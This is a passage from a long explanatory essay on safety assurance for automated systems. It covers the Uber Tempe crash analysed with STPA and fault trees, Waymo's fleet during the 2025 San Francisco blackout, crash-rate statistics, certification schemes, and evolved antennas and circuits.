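| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

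The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### A changing label and a short memory

The classifier never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and the tracking rules made this mistake much worse. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. The system assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

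Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's past positions. Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions, so the system treated the woman as stationary after most changes. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she was travelling along the next lane. It therefore alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which had her crossing in front of the car. She walked roughly 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds, and a system that had kept her positions could have detected this movement.

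The rule relied on stable labels, which the classifier did not supply. Considered alone, the rule may have seemed sensible, because if an object turns out to be something else, its earlier measurements might belong to something else too. A wrong label that stayed constant might have done less harm, because the system would have kept the record of her sideways movement. Someone who tested the classifier image by image would have counted the wrong labels but not the changes between them.

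Classifying the pedestrian correctly would have helped only if the system had kept that classification. The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their observed movement if it classified them consistently.

The classifier failed, but the prediction rules worked as Uber had designed them. Engineers call this kind of clash between individually reasonable functions a feature interaction, and researchers have since built software that searches for such interactions.

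### Two rules for emergencies

The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it braked up to its limits if that would avoid the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

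Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

Together, however, the rules defeated their purpose, because the car would not brake hard in an emergency unless the hazard went away or another path opened up during the one-second delay. The system defined an emergency as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, but after the delay it would brake hard only if the permitted braking could now resolve it.

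Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within the limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the rules, as designed, let braking force build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber also raised the limit on this build-up from 5 to 20 m/s² each second. With that change, the same calculation gives a collision speed of about 23 mph.

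### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system controlled the car. Uber and Volvo had considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's braking commands if it received commands from both.

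Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car missed her, usually because slowing down gave her time to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going at or just above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

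The factory system was off by design, so it did not fail. Turning it off without an equivalent replacement created the danger. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority, so both systems could run together.

### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber told operators to watch the road with their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. But the operator in the Tempe crash spent 34% of the driving time looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

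The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. Supervising a car is harder than driving one because the operator must also judge whether the car will react. The car normally slowed for obstacles, and Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have lost some of those seconds waiting for the car to brake. The system gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

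People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency. It tends to get worse as the machine gets more reliable, so a better driving system could have made this operator less effective as a safeguard. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety management among the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable because the NTSB itself had described how predictably people in that position lose vigilance. His objection is a fair criticism of the design, but streaming a show throughout a drive goes well beyond a lapse of attention. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for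 AI-based systems. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court.

### What the company and the state checked

Uber had good reason to expect both a jaywalking pedestrian and an inattentive operator. It used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, but its software did not include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

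In autumn 2017, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do. But the second operator had also helped watch the road and discouraged the driver from watching television. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, either of which might have led it to weigh this loss against the benefit of running more cars.

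Nobody outside the company had approved the design. Arizona did not require an application to test automated vehicles, and the federal road safety regulator only invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that experience could not replace an argument about what would happen when someone crossed the road at night.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

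System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding such problems before an accident. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a matter of control and argue that accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

1. Analysts list the losses that they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint. For Uber's car, the hazard is "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from people", and the constraint is that it must. They can add a second constraint for when the first fails: if the vehicle gets too close, it must minimise the harm.
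2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down and feedback comes up. Here, Arizona is at the top, followed by Uber's management, the operator, the driving system, and finally the brakes and steering.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They work out why that might happen. Often the controller has a wrong picture of what it controls, as Uber's system did when it took the woman for a stationary object.

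The third step uses a fixed set of questions based on the four ways a control action can be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists them: the controller provides the action in the wrong situation, does not provide it when needed, provides it too early or too late, or continues it too long or stops it too soon.

For Uber's car, part of the analysis might look like this:

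| Type | Unsafe control action | Reason | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The driving system does not brake hard | It may do so only if this prevents the collision | Brake hard whenever this would reduce harm |
| Wrong situation | The driving system switches off Volvo's braking near pedestrians | The two systems interfere with each other | Make them compatible or fully replace Volvo's braking |
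| Too late | The driving system reacts 1.5 seconds before impact | Each new label erases the woman's past positions | Keep positions when the label changes |
| Too long | The driving system holds back braking for a full second | It waits for the operator without alerting her | Alert the operator at once and do not hold back braking |
| Not provided | The operator does not brake | She is watching her phone | Monitor the operator's attention during the drive |
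| Not provided | Supervisors do not stop her using her phone | They rarely review the recordings | Review recordings routinely |

The control structure also shows where feedback was missing. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency but received no signal that one had begun, and Arizona received no information it could have acted on about the test programme's safety.

### What a fault tree would have shown

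A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the failures below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must occur. A simple tree for Tempe would have an AND gate at the top, because the car hits the pedestrian only if both the driving system and the operator fail to brake. An OR gate under the driving system would join failures of the lidar, radar, computer and brakes.

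None of those components failed. The system reported no faults, and investigators found no mechanical defects. A fault tree containing only component failures would therefore have ruled out the crash, since one input to the AND gate was false.

The tree can also give a misleading probability. In an example with invented figures, the driving system fails in one dangerous encounter in 1,000 and the operator misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both occur in one encounter in 100,000. But if the operator looks away 34% of the time and misses everything that happens then, both occur in about one in 2,900. The calculation should use the operator's error rate when supervising a car that seldom makes mistakes, which may be much higher than her error rate when driving.

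An experienced analyst might add "a new label erases the object's positions" to the tree, but nothing in the tree prompts them to do so. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) similarly notes that breaking a design down into functions and asking how each might fail does not help to find functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. Uber's car had both problems. It had no function for predicting that a jaywalker would cross, and its emergency rules were unsafe even when they worked as designed.

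### Objections to STPA

STPA does not produce probabilities, so a regulator cannot use the table above to determine whether a car will kill fewer people than a human driver. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for random events with a stable pattern, and that software and people do not behave this way. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

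The reply is right about Uber's emergency rules, which did the same thing every time, but engineers could have measured how often the classifier changed its labels and how often operators looked away. They can use an STPA to identify which of these rates matter, and then statistics to decide whether the rates are tolerable. Without such figures, they would struggle to rank a long list of scenarios by anything except the severity of the loss.

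The method also depends on the analyst. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on automated driving, criticises abstract hazards such as "the autopilot carries out an unsafe driving manoeuvre". If the hazard does not specify what is unsafe, the analyst has to work this out later while identifying the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas warn against the same mistake and tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. Their rules and the four standard questions help reviewers spot omissions. But the analyst still needs to know the design, because one who drew the driving system as a single box would never find the rule that erased past positions.

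Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes and more, at a much lower cost. This is a strong claim from the developers of the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details.

The most serious objection to the Tempe table is hindsight. Anyone who has read the NTSB's findings can sort them into four categories, so the table does not show that STPA would have prevented the crash. Leveson and Thomas recommend a different method, CAST, for analysing past accidents and reserve STPA for anticipating future ones. A fairer test is to give analysts a design without telling them about its accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such cases only the analysts using STPA found the cause.

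An analyst using the method at Uber in 2017 would probably have found the problem with emergency braking, because "the system does not brake when a collision is imminent" is one of the first entries the method requires. The analyst would probably also have found the missing alert and the supervisors' unused recordings. It is less certain that the analyst would have found the erased positions, because that required connecting a detail of the tracking software with the classifier's tendency to reclassify objects.

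### Recent uses for AI

Researchers have since applied STPA well beyond vehicles. The 2025 hazard analysis applied it to frontier AI, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the danger that people lose control of AI systems. The method suits this subject because it can include developers, operators and regulators as controllers, and does not need a record of past failures. Without such a record, however, it is difficult to check whether the analysis has found the hazards that matter.

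*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to help carry out the analysis. STPA links every scenario to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, and updating those links by hand is laborious. Software can help with that, and a language model can suggest entries that a tired analyst would miss. But a model given only a general description of a car would be no more likely to find Uber's tracking rule than a person given the same description, and a long, well-organised table might make the omission harder to notice.

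## Robotaxi fleets in cities

Unlike the Uber car in the Tempe crash, robotaxis carry passengers with no operator on board, and a single remote team helps the whole fleet. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). The vehicles also depend on the same software, mobile networks and city traffic lights. A fault in any of these can stop many cars at once or cause them all to make the same mistake, and testing one car is unlikely to reveal that.

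### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the intersection until someone answers.

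Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
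| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and agents fall behind |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
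| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Calculating a failure rate from these two figures would require knowing how many of the stops took place at dark signals.

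The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes many others went unrecorded because staff were busy. Its emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. In June 2025, five calls to the hotline had also produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

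The blackout also increased the need for clear streets. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507, because power cuts trap people in lifts and set off alarms. Multiplying the average chance of a blocked street by the average number of emergencies would underestimate the danger, because the blackout raised both at the same time.

Accounts of that cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile coverage failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both may have contributed, and in either case the cars depended on a link that the blackout weakened for all of them at once.

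### One agent for a hundred cars

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a small remote team can be ample on most days and hopeless on one.

Suppose a fleet has 1,200 cars and each sends a help request once every two hours, making ten requests a minute. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, five agents are busy on average. The requests arrive independently, so the number of agents needed at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events. With a mean of five, more than 12 are needed only about 0.2% of the time. The company therefore puts 12 agents on duty, one for every hundred cars.

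Then the lights go out across a district where 400 of the cars are driving. Each now reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation. Twelve agents can answer 24 requests a minute, but the 400 cars would generate up to 133. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest cannot add requests any faster than the agents answer them:

- Driving: 24 cars a minute × 3 minutes = 72 cars
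- Talking to an agent: 12 cars
- Waiting at an intersection: 400 − 72 − 12 = 316 cars

Each request waits about 13 minutes (316 ÷ 24), even if the other 800 cars send no requests. No car has malfunctioned, and stopping to check is a cautious choice for each one.

Reducing the number of requests would help more than hiring more agents. If the cars sent requests at only one dark signal in 20, requests from the district would occupy three or four agents and those from the rest of the fleet about the same number, well within the capacity of the usual 12.

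The example leaves out the effect of stopped cars on other traffic, and this effect makes things worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent may then have to free one car before another can move, which is hard if the company's system handles every car as a separate case.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the December blackout, Waymo enabled staff to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests, and added an alert to warn staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

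These changes address the cause of the queue, but they also remove some human checks. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the agents were correcting the cars, which outsiders do not know. In 2026 the office of Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The agents can also make mistakes. The report cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

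A fix for blackouts may not help with the next event that disrupts many robotaxis at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymos contributed to gridlock during the city's holiday celebrations on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for automated vehicles at major events and in emergencies. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile coverage, block roads and start fires within minutes.

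### How many miles prove what

Companies usually support their safety claims with miles driven. The calculation is the same as for failure-free hours of testing, with miles in place of hours. To claim with 95% confidence that fatal crashes occur at a rate below λ per mile, a company needs m miles without one, where:

e<sup>−λm</sup> = 0.05, so m = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. If each death is treated as a separate crash, a company's cars would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 250 million, miles without a death to show that they are no worse than this average. The requirement rises to about 395 million miles if one death occurs and about 525 million if two occur. Showing that the cars are twice as safe as the average would require double each figure.

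After 7.14 million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 42 deaths per 100 million miles, or 35 times the national average, so this mileage provides almost no evidence about the death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 0.42, which would be far better than human drivers but is too low by a factor of 100.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That distance would be just enough to support the weakest of these claims if nobody had died, but Waymo published only a combined count of deaths and serious injuries. The total also includes miles driven with many versions of the software, and the national average is a poor comparison for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and motorways.

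### The newest comparisons with human drivers

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they allow firmer conclusions. On its safety data page, Waymo uses those 271.3 million miles to compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets in five urban areas. It takes its own crashes from federally required reports and the human rates from police records, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The figures are crashes per million miles.

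| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

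The human benchmark is more disputable than the count of Waymo's crashes. Human drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% are missing and raises the any-injury benchmark to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in any-injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

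Waymo's staff produced this comparison, although the company publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a separate comparison by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo must report even trivial contacts, so IIHS had to judge which crashes would normally have led to a police report. It counted 21.6% of the crashes in its sample, while Jang's criteria gave 26.8%, which suggests that the size of the reduction depends partly on that judgement.

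An earlier comparison used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with newer cars that had driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

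Jang, who lists no institution, studied the types of crashes rather than their frequency, so he could include companies that do not publish their mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while the two were equally common for human drivers. Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. Crashes of empty taxis look milder because there is nobody inside to injure, but empty seats cannot explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

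This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on ordinary days, but it is barely relevant to events like the blackout. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so a stationary car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes is not counted.

The formula for miles doesn't work here either, because it assumes failures are independent. The 829 cars in San Francisco were in the same blackout with the same software and the same remote team, so they count as closer to one observation than to 829. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one large blackout in ten will paralyse the fleet, a company would need 29 large blackouts in which the fleet was never paralysed, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. If each of 15 cities had one every five years, that would take almost ten years, and the software and the size of the fleet would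 have changed many times. Simulations of the whole service and drills with the emergency departments are more practical. San Francisco has asked the state to require such exercises.

### Safety cases for a whole service

The SMIRK safety case covers one learned component. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle and the activities that support it, such as maintenance and data links. Koopman led its drafting. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a list of driving tests.

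UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. For example, a company might claim that agents answer 99% of confirmation requests within ten seconds. If it tracked this figure separately for each city, it would notice the claim failing long before hundreds of cars had stopped. Waymo added a similar alert after the blackout. An indicator helps only if someone has recognised that the safety argument relies on what it measures, and a team that thinks about one car at a time may assume that agents will always answer promptly.

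In 2022, Hawkins and other researchers at the University of York published SACE, guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments. It complements AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's team followed for the learned component. Developers first describe the environment and the system's role in it, then identify hazardous scenarios and define how the system should operate safely in them. They derive requirements from this and check them as the design becomes more detailed. They must also show what happens if the system leaves the conditions it was designed for.

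That last step is difficult for a blackout. Each of the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed was within the conditions it had planned for, but the number dark at once was new. A description of operating conditions that lists only features of a single road, such as its speed limit, weather and signals, leaves out that number. Developers could add the number of cars that need help at once, and specify what the fleet should do when it exceeds a limit.

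International rules are also moving towards safety cases. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 157 in 2020, but it does not apply to robotaxis. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, with a driver who must take over when alerted. The forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would cover robotaxis. The draft combines a safety case, tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring and reporting in service. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

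### Recalls and restricted permits

American regulators therefore rely heavily on correcting vehicles already in use. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 because they might not recognise freeway construction zones, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Because the vehicles share software, a single update can correct the whole fleet, but it can also spread a new fault or an inadequate repair across it.

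The construction-zone repair did not work well enough. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May and resumed it later in the year. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from all freeways in the state. Waymo then stopped its freeway service elsewhere too, but continued on surface streets.

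Before it lifts the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's crash record could not have established this in advance, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

### Dynamic certification

California had in effect approved one use, withdrawn part of it and set conditions for restoring it. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes making such adjustments the normal method of approval. A regulator would certify a list of permitted pairs of uses and contexts, and revise it as evidence accumulates. For a robotaxi, one pair might be "carry passengers" and "surface streets in daylight".

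The evidence comes from three kinds of testing, and developers can return to an earlier kind when they learn something unexpected:

- Early-phase testing: engineers model the system and test it in a laboratory or simulator, while changes are still cheap.
- Transitional testing: they take it into controlled real places and deliberately look for situations in which it fails.
- Confirmatory testing: they release it for the permitted uses and monitor it closely, partly to find out whether it does what its users expect.

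Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. They model it as a Markov decision process, like the designers of ACAS X, but leave some probabilities as unknown parameters. With invented numbers, suppose the drone crosses 20 blocks, loses its connection over each with probability p, and has a 1% chance of finding the robot beneath it when it lands. The chance of hitting the robot is:

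(1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>) × 0.01

In a suburb where p is 0.1%, this is about one in 5,000 flights. In a city where dense buildings raise p to 2%, it is one in 300. If the regulator accepts one in 1,000, it can permit flights wherever p is below about 0.5%. The developers then know to measure p before they ask for a wider permit. They could also change the design, for instance so that the drone lands only on roofs.

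However, the model describes only one drone. If a network failure disconnected a thousand drones, they would all land at once, even in a suburb where p had been low for years. Adding up separate flights would not reveal this. For a fleet, the permitted context should therefore include its size and anything its vehicles all depend on. San Francisco has asked for something similar, with emergency plans that companies must update as their fleets and service areas grow.

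Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to drug approval, where the FDA first permits limited uses and allows wider use later. But unlike a drug trial, which enrolls volunteers, confirmatory testing on public roads always involves people who have not agreed to take part. The patient waiting for the delayed ambulance, for example, had not agreed to help test Waymo's remote assistance.

A one-off approval also exposes the public to faults, because no laboratory can reproduce a whole city and some faults will appear in public whatever the procedure. A regulator who has planned for these faults can restrict the system sooner. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, stress that permissions must be able to shrink as well as grow. If robotaxis cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, keeping them off the road until every fault is known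 would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

This is a reasonable defence of gradual approval, but it depends on regulators and cities seeing the evidence, and in California they see only part of it. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its stoppage figures for the blackout but still claims that its regular reports are confidential, so San Francisco cannot check where Waymo's cars stop or for how long. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo also opposes a rule that would require it to submit a new attestation to the CPUC when it changes its operating conditions in ways that affect its passenger safety plan. It argues that such attestations are meant for new companies without road experience.

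## Evolved designs and evolved tests

A robotaxi is hard to approve partly because nobody can test it against everything it may meet in a city. Evolutionary search, which improves designs by trial and selection, can produce things that engineers can test far more thoroughly, such as a bent wire or a few lines of code. Engineers also evolve tests, using the search to look for dangerous situations.

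### A search on a small problem

Suppose a delivery drone can lift 10 kg, and five parcels weigh 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 kg. The task is to load as much weight as possible. Five digits can represent any load, with 1 for a parcel on board and 0 for one left behind.

1. Population: the computer creates some random loads, such as 10000, 01010, 00101 and 11000.
2. Fitness: it scores each load by its weight, or zero if the drone cannot lift it. These four score 6, 8, 5 and 0.
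3. Selection: it keeps the two best, 10000 and 01010.
4. Variation: it joins the first two digits of 10000 to the last three of 01010, which gives 10010 and scores 9. It then flips a random digit. If that is the last one, the result is 10011, which scores 10.

Most random changes make a load worse, so a real search repeats these steps over many generations.

An engineer can check the result by adding 6, 3 and 1, without knowing how many generations the search took or why the last digit flipped. A safety case for an evolved product can therefore be based on tests of the product, which is useful because the search leaves no design reasoning to review.

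This works only if the engineer can state everything the product must do and check it in the conditions of use. If the drone must also be balanced but the score does not include balance, a 10 kg load may tip it over. Adding up the weights again will not reveal the omission.

### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites of about 25 kg each. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the requirements were numerical. The antenna's signal between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The antenna also had to reflect little power back to the transmitter, weigh under 165 grams, and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide.

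The search evolved instructions for building an antenna, such as "add a wire of this length" and "rotate by this angle". A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the fitness function combined its shortfalls into one number. The final antenna had four identical, oddly bent arms.

While this antenna was going through flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed some signal within 40 degrees of its axis, but the four arms' symmetry left none along the axis itself. The team changed the fitness function, switched to a single arm, and had a new prototype within a month. Tests in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs radio reflections, confirmed that it met the new requirements. It flew on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

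An antenna suits this kind of assurance because engineers can measure its signal in every relevant direction, whether a person or a program designed it. They had also measured a contractor's conventional antenna on a mock-up of the satellite. A pair of the conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, compared with 93% for a pair of evolved ones. The change of orbit shows the limit of such tests, because the four-armed antenna was acceptable only for the requirements that engineers had written down.

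### A circuit that its diagram does not explain

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose cells a user can rewire by loading new settings. According to Thompson's paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the circuit was meant to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other.

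The circuit had 100 cells, no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task impossible because a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Thompson ran a population of 50 circuits, each described by 1,800 bits, for 5,000 generations. Testing each circuit took five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

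Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He set cells to constant values one after another and kept each change if the circuit still performed. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Reviewers who relied on the circuit diagram would have removed these cells as useless.

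Behavioural tests were more informative, but their results applied only to narrow conditions. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour.

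Thompson did not try a second chip in these experiments. He suspected that one would cause trouble because nominally identical chips differ slightly. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would include the conditions of use in the fitness measure, but he did not promise that it would work.

NASA's team had a milder version of this problem. They could not build branching antennas precisely enough, so they excluded branches from the second search. They could anticipate what would vary between antennas because the physics of wires is well understood. An assessor of Thompson's circuit would not know which properties of the chip to keep constant.

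*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* presents it as an advantage that circuits evolved in hardware can use features of their surroundings that no experimenter specified. In a safety-critical product this would be a serious disadvantage, because the circuit could depend on a feature that nobody has listed, and that feature could disappear without anyone noticing.

### High scores for a useless circuit

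Thompson's experiment also includes a well-documented flaw in a fitness measure. A device called an integrator added up the circuit's output voltage during each half-second tone. Leaving out a constant factor, the score was:

fitness = | k<sub>1</sub> × readings for 1 kHz − k<sub>2</sub> × readings for 10 kHz |

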